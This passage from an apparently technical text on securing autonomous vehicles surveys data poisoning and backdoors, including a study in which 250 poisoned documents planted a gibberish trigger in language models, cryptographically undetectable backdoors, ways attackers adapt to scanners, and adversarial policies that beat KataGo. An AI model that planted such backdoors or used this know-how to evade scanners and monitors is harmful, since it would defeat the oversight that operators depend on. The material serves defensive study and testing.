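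Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This test used only one sign, and their attacker controlled the whole training procedure, unlike someone who can only slip recordings into the van's data.

Engineers cannot test every trigger that might activate a backdoor. A sticker of four by four squares in eight colours allows 8¹⁶ patterns, or about 280 trillion, even at a fixed size and position. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing for the US Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers "intractable". It recommends making backdoors hard to plant and, for attacks meant to degrade performance, also using runtime monitors. It recommends that testers check these monitors by planting a backdoor themselves.

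The chapter also finds, more reassuringly, that published attacks assume unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary security makes unlikely in a deployed system. This is a fair objection to much of the research, but a person who arranges objects in a street needs no access to the model. The National Academies themselves list camouflage and deception among the ways to poison training data despite strong cyber defences.

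A test can expose a bias against snowy signs if it includes enough of them and they are labelled correctly. But the van's operator may split one month's labelled recordings into training and test sets, so that both contain the same wrong labels. Suppose 2% of the test images show snowy stop signs, and a dishonest labeller has marked them all as speed limits. A poisoned detector that has learned the error scores 100%, while a detector that reads every sign correctly scores 98%. The test would lead the engineers to release the poisoned version. They need test recordings from a separate source, labelled by different people.

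### How much poison an attack needs

In early poisoning experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

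The team simulated the poisoning on a local copy of the dataset, without altering anyone else's data. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The attack changed the resulting model's classification of the targeted image 60% of the time. The team also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether more clean training data protects a model against poisoning. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents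 but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. This fits the explanation above, because clean examples without the trigger do not contradict the poisoned ones, no matter how many clean examples are added.

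The study covers only language models and a few simple behaviours, so 250 is not an estimate for object detectors. If the underlying reason also applies to detectors, it weakens one of the van's planned protections, the threat model's cap on the share of data that any one place can supply. A cap of 0.1% allows 100 recordings in a set of 100,000 and 10,000 in a set of ten million, so it becomes looser as the fleet grows. The engineers would do better to cap the number of recordings from each place.

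Published experiments on LiDAR detectors report larger shares. In *Mirage*, Parsons (2026) planted a clean-label backdoor without knowing the detector's internals. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, PointPillars, a widely used detector, misclassified 73% of objects with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class and otherwise performed almost normally.

*MOBA* (2025) accounts for the material of a physical trigger, because surfaces differ in how they reflect laser light. It simulates this reflection to create the poisoned examples and evaluates the attack on data recorded outdoors. It reports high success rates from varied viewpoints, including against detectors that combine camera and LiDAR. This matters for the van's rule that two of three sensor types must agree before it brakes fully. If the operator trains the camera and LiDAR detectors on recordings of the same staged scenes, one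 poisoning campaign could affect both without anyone interfering with either sensor on the day.

Developers often enlarge a training set with artificial variants of its examples. Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested whether this dilutes poisoned data by using a generative network to produce new point clouds from poisoned public datasets. The poisoning persisted, spread to the new data and affected the classifiers' decisions.

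### Searching the finished model

An operator who cannot inspect all the training data may want to inspect the trained detector instead. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded work on this from 2020 through its TrojAI programme, which concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and never see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods of detection.

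Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when analysts have a reference set of comparable ones. In large, complex models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to the trigger. In its simplest form, an analyst picks a class t and searches for the smallest change δ such that

h(x + δ) = t for most inputs x.

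Making a detector classify most images as speed-limit signs normally takes a large change to the images. If a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough, the detector probably has a backdoor. Searching for such a patch takes far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

Trigger inversion also finds weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained on unmanipulated data may have learned a shortcut, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it like a planted trigger. An alarm is therefore poor evidence of sabotage. This hardly matters for deciding whether to release version 15, since the detector has an exploitable fault either way.

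Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another, so a good record on image classifiers is weak evidence that a method will work on a LiDAR detector. The programme's teams could not be certain that they had completely removed a backdoor. If the van's operator finds a backdoor in the detector, retraining it from scratch on recordings of known origin is safer than trying to repair it.

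A clean scan is weaker evidence that a detector has no backdoor if an attacker can adapt to the scanner. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a scanner clears 90% of sound detectors and 10% of backdoored ones. For the claim "version 15 has no backdoor", the measure of evidence from *Assurance 2.0* is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. If the attacker picks a kind of trigger for which the scanner clears 80% of backdoored detectors, the measure drops to about 0.06.

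### Backdoors that no scan can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can be impossible in practice for a scanner to detect a backdoor. The attacker in the paper is a company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key.

One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input. If the signature is present, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as before. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works on any model, but the check is guaranteed to stay hidden only from someone limited to submitting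 inputs and observing outputs.

Another construction resists detection even by a client who has the model's parameters and all its training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts. To distinguish these from genuine random numbers, the client would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features, and a similar version covers networks with one hidden layer. It is an open question whether anyone could do the same to a modern object detector.

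The result also applies only if the attacker trains the model. A person who leaves objects on a pavement does not choose the random numbers the operator uses in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably still be detectable, because statistical methods can pick up their traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something related for backdoors that enter only through labels. Let S be the attacker's labelled sample, Train the training procedure, and B a check for whether the backdoor acts on an input. Then

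h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

separates triggers from ordinary inputs as accurately as the backdoor itself does. Training is thus a way to learn the attacker's rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to plant.

The theorem offers the van's operator limited reassurance, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and the operator will have none before the first attack. It concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a separate task from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attacks whose training examples differ systematically from the inputs used later, which probably include clean-label methods such as the one in *Mirage*. Kaneko's experiments support the theorem, but they used language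 models.

For the van, these results mean that it matters who runs the training. If a contractor does, the operator can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the contractor ran the agreed procedure. Such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself, and they do not help much when the operator has also hired the contractor for its expertise in designing the procedure.

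### Records, signatures and filters

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset maintainers publish a hash for every image, so that users can tell whether they have downloaded what the maintainer originally collected. Six of the ten maintainers they contacted did so. On the open web, a strict check would also reject many usable images. It would have rejected about 175 million of the LAION-400M images, which had changed within months, apparently for harmless reasons. The van's operator stores its own recordings and has no reason to alter them, so it can reject every mismatch without losing much usable data.

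Hashes and signatures protect a recording after it is made but, as the threat analysis noted, cannot reveal that the scene was staged. It could help a little if the operator held recordings for a few weeks before training on them, because reviewers would have time to notice that an odd object appeared on one corner and then vanished. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for new Wikipedia content after finding that attackers could predict when the site's regular snapshots would copy a given article and make a malicious edit just beforehand. As an alternative, they proposed randomising the order in which articles are copied.

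Filters look for examples that differ from the rest. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning a training set by comparing it with verified examples, which must be ones an attacker could not influence. Many filters also assume that only a small fraction of the data is bad. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption can fail for models that learn in stages, because an attacker may control all the data of one stage. If the van starts serving a new district and somebody stages most of the unusual scenes it encounters there in the first month, the staged scenes will look normal for that district.

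A strict filter is also most likely to discard recordings of rare sights, such as a new sign design or a sign half covered in snow, which are part of the reason the operator retrains every month. A weaker filter still forces the attacker to supply more examples. If an attack needs 250 examples in the training set and the filter catches 90% of those supplied, the attacker has to supply about 2,500.

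### Training on partitions and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that does not depend on recognising the poison. They divide the training set into k separate partitions, train one classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. A rule based only on the example itself assigns it to a partition, so adding or removing one example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. One changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two. The result for a given input thus stays the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

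ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and a rule for ties can lower the figure by one. If 42 of 50 classifiers vote "stop sign" and 6 vote "speed limit", ρ is 18. Altering an existing example counts twice, as one removal and one addition.

The method was tested on a German traffic-sign dataset with 39,209 training images in 43 classes. If the attacker can change only labels, each classifier can safely learn from all the images while using only the labels in its own partition, which makes it much more accurate.

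| What the attacker can change | Partitions | Accuracy without an attack | Guarantee for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 89.20% | 20 additions or removals |
| Images and labels | 100 | 55.90% | 4 additions or removals |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.09% | 25 label changes |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.80% | 176 label changes |

With 100 partitions, each classifier had so few images that the vote became both less accurate and easier to change. The label-only version suits the threat of a dishonest labelling company, but it does not protect against staged scenes, which alter the images. In either version, the guarantee covers only whether the answer would change, not whether it is correct.

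According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger cannot fool an unpoisoned model by itself. A sticker that also works as a decoy breaks this condition, so the operator would need a separate guarantee about inputs during operation.

A staged scene poses a problem that the traffic-sign experiment did not, because several vans may record it in 500 frames, far more than the guarantee of 20. A rule based on pixel values would scatter these frames over all 50 partitions, and every classifier would learn from the scene. The operator could instead assign recordings by place, so that all frames from one corner end up in one partition and affect one vote. The guarantee would then apply to the number of places, and with the 42 to 6 vote an attacker would have to influence places in at least 18 partitions.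 The location data must come from a source the attacker cannot falsify, so satellite navigation alone is not enough.

Each of the 50 detectors would be trained on only a fiftieth of the town's places, and the van would have to run all of them on every frame. The published results concern classifiers that label whole images, so the operator would first have to work out how detectors should vote on the position of a box. A much better general method may not exist, because under the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), which nobody has proved in general, partition voting with the most data-efficient learners is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

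### A month of retraining

The delivery vehicle's monthly loop corrects the detector's mistakes by collecting recordings on which the detector did badly, but this also makes staged scenes more likely to be selected. Suppose the fleet records 20 million frames in a month and the operator selects 100,000 for labelling, mostly those on which the detector was unsure. An ordinary frame has about a 0.5% chance of selection. Somebody leaves a strange object beside a stop sign, vans pass it 40 times and record 25 frames each time, and the selection software picks half of the 1,000 frames. The scene now makes up 500 of the 100,000 training frames, or 0.5%, although it was only 0.005% of what the fleet recorded.

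That is the same share as in the *Mirage* experiment, but the attack would not necessarily succeed 73% of the time. Parsons chose the poisoned samples and put them into the dataset directly, whereas a person in the street has to rely on the vans to record the scene well and on honest people to label it. The 500 frames also show one corner from similar angles, so they may affect the detector less than 500 varied examples would. The operator can remove much of the attacker's advantage with little effort by selecting at most, say, 20 frames per place each month.

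The National Academies call the risk that an adversary will manipulate operational recordings "an inherent trade-off" of retraining on them. Retraining less often would give attackers fewer opportunities, but the van would spend more time using a detector that has not been trained on the town's new signs.

Partitioning training data by time can limit an attack's effect, but it can also delay adaptation to real changes. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) uses the dates of the training data to give guarantees against attacks that began recently or lasted only a short time. In a simplified version for the van, 11 detectors each learn from a different month's data and vote. If they vote nine to two, an attack that lasted three months cannot change the result. But if the town introduces a new sign design, the detectors trained on earlier months may not recognise it, and it could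 take six months for a majority to do so.

An attacker can also poison the training data gradually over many months. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research. If engineers accept a new version whenever its accuracy on snowy signs is at most one percentage point below the previous version's, a loss of half a point a month passes every time and adds up to six points in a year. They should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that verifies each new task against earlier ones, and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. This result does not cover an attacker who poisons a steady share of the monthly updates.

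Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but operators cannot rely on it to remove one. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly reduced the attack's success, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US detector on clean Swedish signs. The new detector was right on 74.9% of clean images but only 61.6% of those with the trigger sticker. The accuracy of a detector without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the sticker covered part of the sign. If the operator builds each version on the previous one, a backdoor from March may therefore still work in June. Training from scratch avoids this only if the March recordings are no longer in the training set.

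The engineers can measure how well their review works by staging scenes themselves. Suppose they add 60 staged scenes to the month's recordings without telling the reviewers, who catch all 60. By the 3/n rule, the reviewers miss fewer than 5% of scenes of that kind, at 95% confidence. The engineers then have to remove the staged scenes before training and, for the next round, invent scenes that the reviewers have not learned to expect.

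## Adversarial search against decision components

False sensor signals, decoys and poisoned data all corrupt what a vehicle perceives. A decision component can fail even when every object in its database is real and in the right place, if somebody nearby behaves in a way it handles badly. Suppose the delivery van's operator replaces the decision component with a learned driving policy, a function that turns the current traffic situation into an action such as braking. The policy rarely crashes in ordinary simulated traffic. An attacker would look for movements by another road user that make this policy crash.

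Let L(π, α) be the probability that policy π fails when the other party behaves according to α. Ordinary tests estimate the average of L over the usual kinds of behaviour, whereas an attacker wants

max over α of L(π, α).

An adversarial policy is an α trained to make π fail. Its success rate is a lower bound on this maximum, because a better attacker may exist. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, where a program that on average plays far better than humans loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

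### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search per move is measured in "visits". The team estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

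The team trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not see its parameters. The attacker started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and the team moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

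The first attacker used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one coaxed KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It also worked without the passing rule, as these results show:

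| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a lost game, and often corrected the estimate only one move before the capture. A runtime monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late.

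The attacker plays badly. Its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, so it learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudges. A person in KataGo's place can capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker convincingly. The attacker was at some disadvantage in that game because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo.

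Good players have little reason to try such a strategy, which helps explain why ordinary play had not exposed the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Those years of expert use tested KataGo extensively, but none of the users had been searching for this kind of failure.

Once the weakness was known, people could exploit it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people later beat both with the ring strategy. A threat model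 for the van should therefore rate the difficulty of discovering an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it.

### Three repairs and their new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and two repairs of their own. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The results for the May 2023 network come from Wang and colleagues, and a dash means that no comparable figure is available.

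| Repair | Wins by an earlier attacker | Wins by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | – | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | – | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
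| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The different settings cannot explain the new attackers' success, because these attackers faced more search than the earlier ones, which makes winning harder. Most won with variants of the ring. A human defends against all the variants in much the same way, but a network that had learned to handle one shape still failed on another. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from recapturing.

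The nine-round repair also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The repaired version lost 66% of its games to the network it started from, with both using 4,096 visits. The vision transformer was meant to test whether convolutional networks caused the vulnerability by judging large groups of stones too locally. The transformer was vulnerable too, which makes that explanation unlikely and points towards self-play training or deep learning more generally.

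The repairs did mean that new attacks needed a lot of compute. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, including the training of the earlier attacker it was built on. This is equivalent to about five weeks on 100 graphics processors, but still only 9% of the compute used to train the network it beat. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

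Results against a newly trained attacker are not easy to find for networks later than the May 2024 one, so it is unclear how well current versions would resist such an attacker. Tseng and colleagues also cite concurrent work on a hybrid of the two network designs, which resisted ring positions better but remained vulnerable.

### Searching for likely failures

The Go attackers could choose any legal move, however strange. Safety engineers usually want to know which failures are likely, and adaptive stress testing searches for those. At each time step t, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a pilot's manoeuvre or a pedestrian's change of direction. Among the sequences that end in a failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

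Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the simulation and p describes how likely each disturbance is in that state. The algorithm receives a reward for a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. If a run ends safely, it also receives a penalty that grows with the miss distance, so near misses guide it towards collisions. It needs a simulator but no knowledge of the tested system's interior.

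Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

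The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly six million random encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. Some of the failures the search found required implausible behaviour, such as a pilot steering the wrong way before obeying an instruction, but others were useful to the developers. In one three-aircraft encounter, all the pilots received the same climb instruction because the aircraft coordinated only in pairs. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

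A variant of the method compares two systems by searching for situations in which only one fails. Across 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, did. The van's engineers could use the same approach to look for crashes that version 15 of a driving policy causes and version 14 avoids, because a better average score for version 15 would not reveal them.

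*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the sensor noise. With one pedestrian near the road, a search based on deep learning took about 800,000 simulation steps, whereas a tree search needed an estimated 491 million to find collisions reliably. In a second scenario, where continuing to walk was enough to cause a collision, the tree search needed only 1.85 million steps.

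In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions gave the designers no reason to change the car. In the third, the car ignored a pedestrian until they stepped into the road, a flaw the designers could fix. The car used a simple rule-based driver that Koren and colleagues call unsafe, so the experiment is better evidence about the search than about automated cars.

Later methods try to exclude crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an opposing car on a simulated two-lane highway and rewards it for a collision only if the collision meets its definition of a valid failure. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) rewards crashes differently depending on whether the tested car is at fault. These rules suit a safety claim but are too strict for a security claim, because an attacker may be willing to drive illegally,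 and the van's operator may want to know about a crash even if a court would blame somebody else. For a security claim, the engineers can drop the penalty for unlikely behaviour and limit the search to what the attacker in their threat model could physically do.

### From the board to the road

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues see Go as an easy case for defenders, because the program is far stronger than any human, the attacker has few legal moves, and the whole game consists of playing against an opponent. They argue that if robustness fails in Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings.

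Physical limits favour the van. An attacker's car cannot appear from nowhere or change speed instantly, and its driver risks being hurt. A Go game can last more than 250 moves, which gives an attacker time to build an elaborate trap, but most encounters in traffic last seconds. The van can also often escape danger by stopping, and a Go player has no comparable option.

Other differences favour the attacker. Both Go players see the whole board, but the van cannot see a cyclist behind a parked lorry, and an attacker can time a movement so that the van sees it too late to react. The attacker could also combine the movement with a false sensor reading. Extra search gave KataGo some protection, but a van in traffic has only a fraction of a second to search. KataGo had also faced an opponent trying to beat it in every training game, while a van trained on ordinary traffic will have met few drivers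 who want to cause a crash.

An attacker may not need to confront the van directly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes attacks that work through neutral third parties, which in traffic might mean getting an uninvolved driver to brake in front of the van. According to *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a few well-timed disturbances can be about as effective as continuous interference, and learning policies that withstand them is still an open challenge.

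Simulations confirm that driving policies have weaknesses of this kind. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), adversarial traffic caused failures in 51.43% of runs for two planners and 25.71% for a third that combined different techniques. These percentages would fit a sample of only 35 runs per planner, with 18 and 9 failures. The third planner failed less often but crashed much harder, at a relative speed of 19.7 metres per second (about 71 km/h), a difference that failure rates alone do not show.

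In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), training on adversarial traffic cut a policy's crash rate from 18.65% to 14.79% in normal scenarios and from 40.31% to 33.27% in adversarial ones. After this training, the policy still crashed more than twice as often in adversarial traffic as in normal traffic.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports larger gains from scenes designed around a particular planner's weaknesses. Collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the planner DiffusionDrive. Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner cut SparseDrive's rate to 19.1% but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8%. Yet those general scenes gave DiffusionDrive its best collision score on a test that replayed recorded traffic, in which the other cars did not react to the planner. The van's engineers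 therefore need tests in which each action changes what happens next. The lower collision rates come from a general benchmark, NeuroNCAP, and do not show how the improved planners would fare against an attacker trained to beat them.

### What an empty search is worth

A single failure in the simulator refutes the claim that no road user can make the policy crash, and anyone with the simulator can replay it. The engineers still have to check on a test track that a simulator error did not cause it. Finding the failure also does not show how often it will occur.

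A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. When Lee and colleagues found no near collision in an encounter, they could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed it. In Tseng and colleagues' tests of the final version of their nine-round repair, one attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, while another, with about five times as much training compute, won 59% under the same conditions. An assessor who had seen only the first result might have approved the repair.

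The measure of evidence from *Assurance 2.0* can express this. Let d be the probability that the search finds a failure if one exists. An empty result is certain if the policy has no failures and has probability 1 − d if it does, so the measure is

(1 − (1 − d)) / (1 + (1 − d)) = d / (2 − d).

A search that finds no faults scores about 0.82 when d = 0.9, but 0.11 when d = 0.2. The value of d depends on the search method, the amount of computation allowed and the search's access to the policy. Engineers can estimate d by planting known faults in a copy of the policy and counting how many the search finds, although natural faults may be harder to find.

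If the test space is small enough, they can also compare the search with an exhaustive one. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) checks an adaptive search against all 1,152 trials on a grid of test conditions. According to the paper, a search confined to the extremes of the test space could miss failures in its interior. Even the full grid cannot rule out a failure between its points, and city traffic has far too many variables for such a grid.

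A search can also find one failure repeatedly and miss the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a drawback of methods that look for individual failures, including adaptive stress testing, and recommends estimating how likely the system is to fail across many kinds of failure. Subset simulation does this by splitting a rare event into more common steps. If one run in ten comes within five metres of a collision, one in ten of those comes within one metre, and one in ten of those crashes, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but struggle when scenarios have many variables. The resulting probability is an average over the modelled traffic,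 so it does not limit what an attacker can do.

A defensible claim about the van would describe the search: "Our search found no crash using 500 GPU-days, unlimited queries to version 15, and control of one other car within normal limits of speed and braking." A reviewer can then ask whether the attacker in the threat model could use more computing time or control two cars. The engineers should run the search against each new version, because replaying the failures found in version 14 only tests version 15 against attacks developed for the earlier version.

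## Reports of deception in the field

Reports from the war in Ukraine and from civil aviation establish that people try to deceive sensors and software, but most give no reliable success rate. In the experiments described so far, researchers knew when an attack was under way and could count how often it worked, but people in the field rarely have this information.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold, contrasting patterns began to circulate on Telegram. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two designs, one with zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, both covering the wheels and tyres. At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's drones included the American-made Hornet, according to the US-funded broadcaster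 RFE/RL. The operator reportedly selects an object, which AI software may have flagged, and the Hornet then flies at it unaided.

Russian military bloggers and outside experts have only inferred the paint's purpose, but their inference is plausible. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a pattern missing from a detector's training images would "certainly" affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. Woo and Lee's random roof patches showed that such a pattern need not be designed against a particular detector.

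Humphreys expects retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles to solve the problem until the Russians change the paint. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might already be such a change, but Newdick had pictures of both designs three days earlier, so they may have appeared together. Newdick adds that the paint could make vehicles easier to find, because a drone could be trained to look for a pattern that nothing else on the battlefield has. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), warns that a detector trained too aggressively on the stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Retraining could therefore restore the detection rate but increase the danger to civilians.

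The paint may not matter much if the drone uses a thermal camera, which responds to heat, or if a person is watching the video. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. A truck then escapes notice only if the software and the operator both miss it:

P(truck overlooked) = P(software misses it) × P(operator misses it, given that the software did).

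Suppose, with made-up figures, that painted stripes raise the share of trucks the software misses from 10% to 60%. If operators spot half of the trucks the software misses, the share that both miss rises from 5% to 30%. If operators spot 95% of them, it rises only from 0.5% to 3%. The benefit of the stripes depends on how closely the operators watch.

Nobody has published hit rates for painted and unpainted trucks. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays an article from The Telegraph, reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but does not separate them by paint. To judge whether the paint works, analysts would need to compare the share of striped trucks among those destroyed with the share among all trucks on the same roads. Four striped trucks out of 100 destroyed might mean that the paint was helping if 20% of the trucks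 on those roads were striped, or that it was attracting attacks if only 1% were. Analysts would also have to consider whether the army had painted the trucks on the most dangerous routes first.

An earlier case has slightly better support. In August 2023, Russian bombers appeared with old tyres on their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane covered this way. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Her remark is informed testimony about the effect on models, but she gave no figures and did not describe any missile that had missed its target.

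The delivery van could meet similar patterns without anyone trying to deceive it. According to Vesti.bg, British test cars often carry zebra-like paint to stop rivals from studying a new design. The engineers can test version 14 on pictures of such cars and, if it misses them, add correctly labelled examples to the next month's training set.

### Decoys for people and decoys for software

Reports have given two explanations for Russia's use of dummy soldiers in Ukraine. In 2024, UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relayed an article in which Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said that mannequins could make human drone operators doubt whether they had the right target. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described mannequins and mock machine guns along supply roads,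 apparently meant to fool drones with machine vision. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* traces the later story largely to a 12-second video from a Ukrainian Telegram channel, which was guessing at the purpose. UNN acknowledges that there are no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

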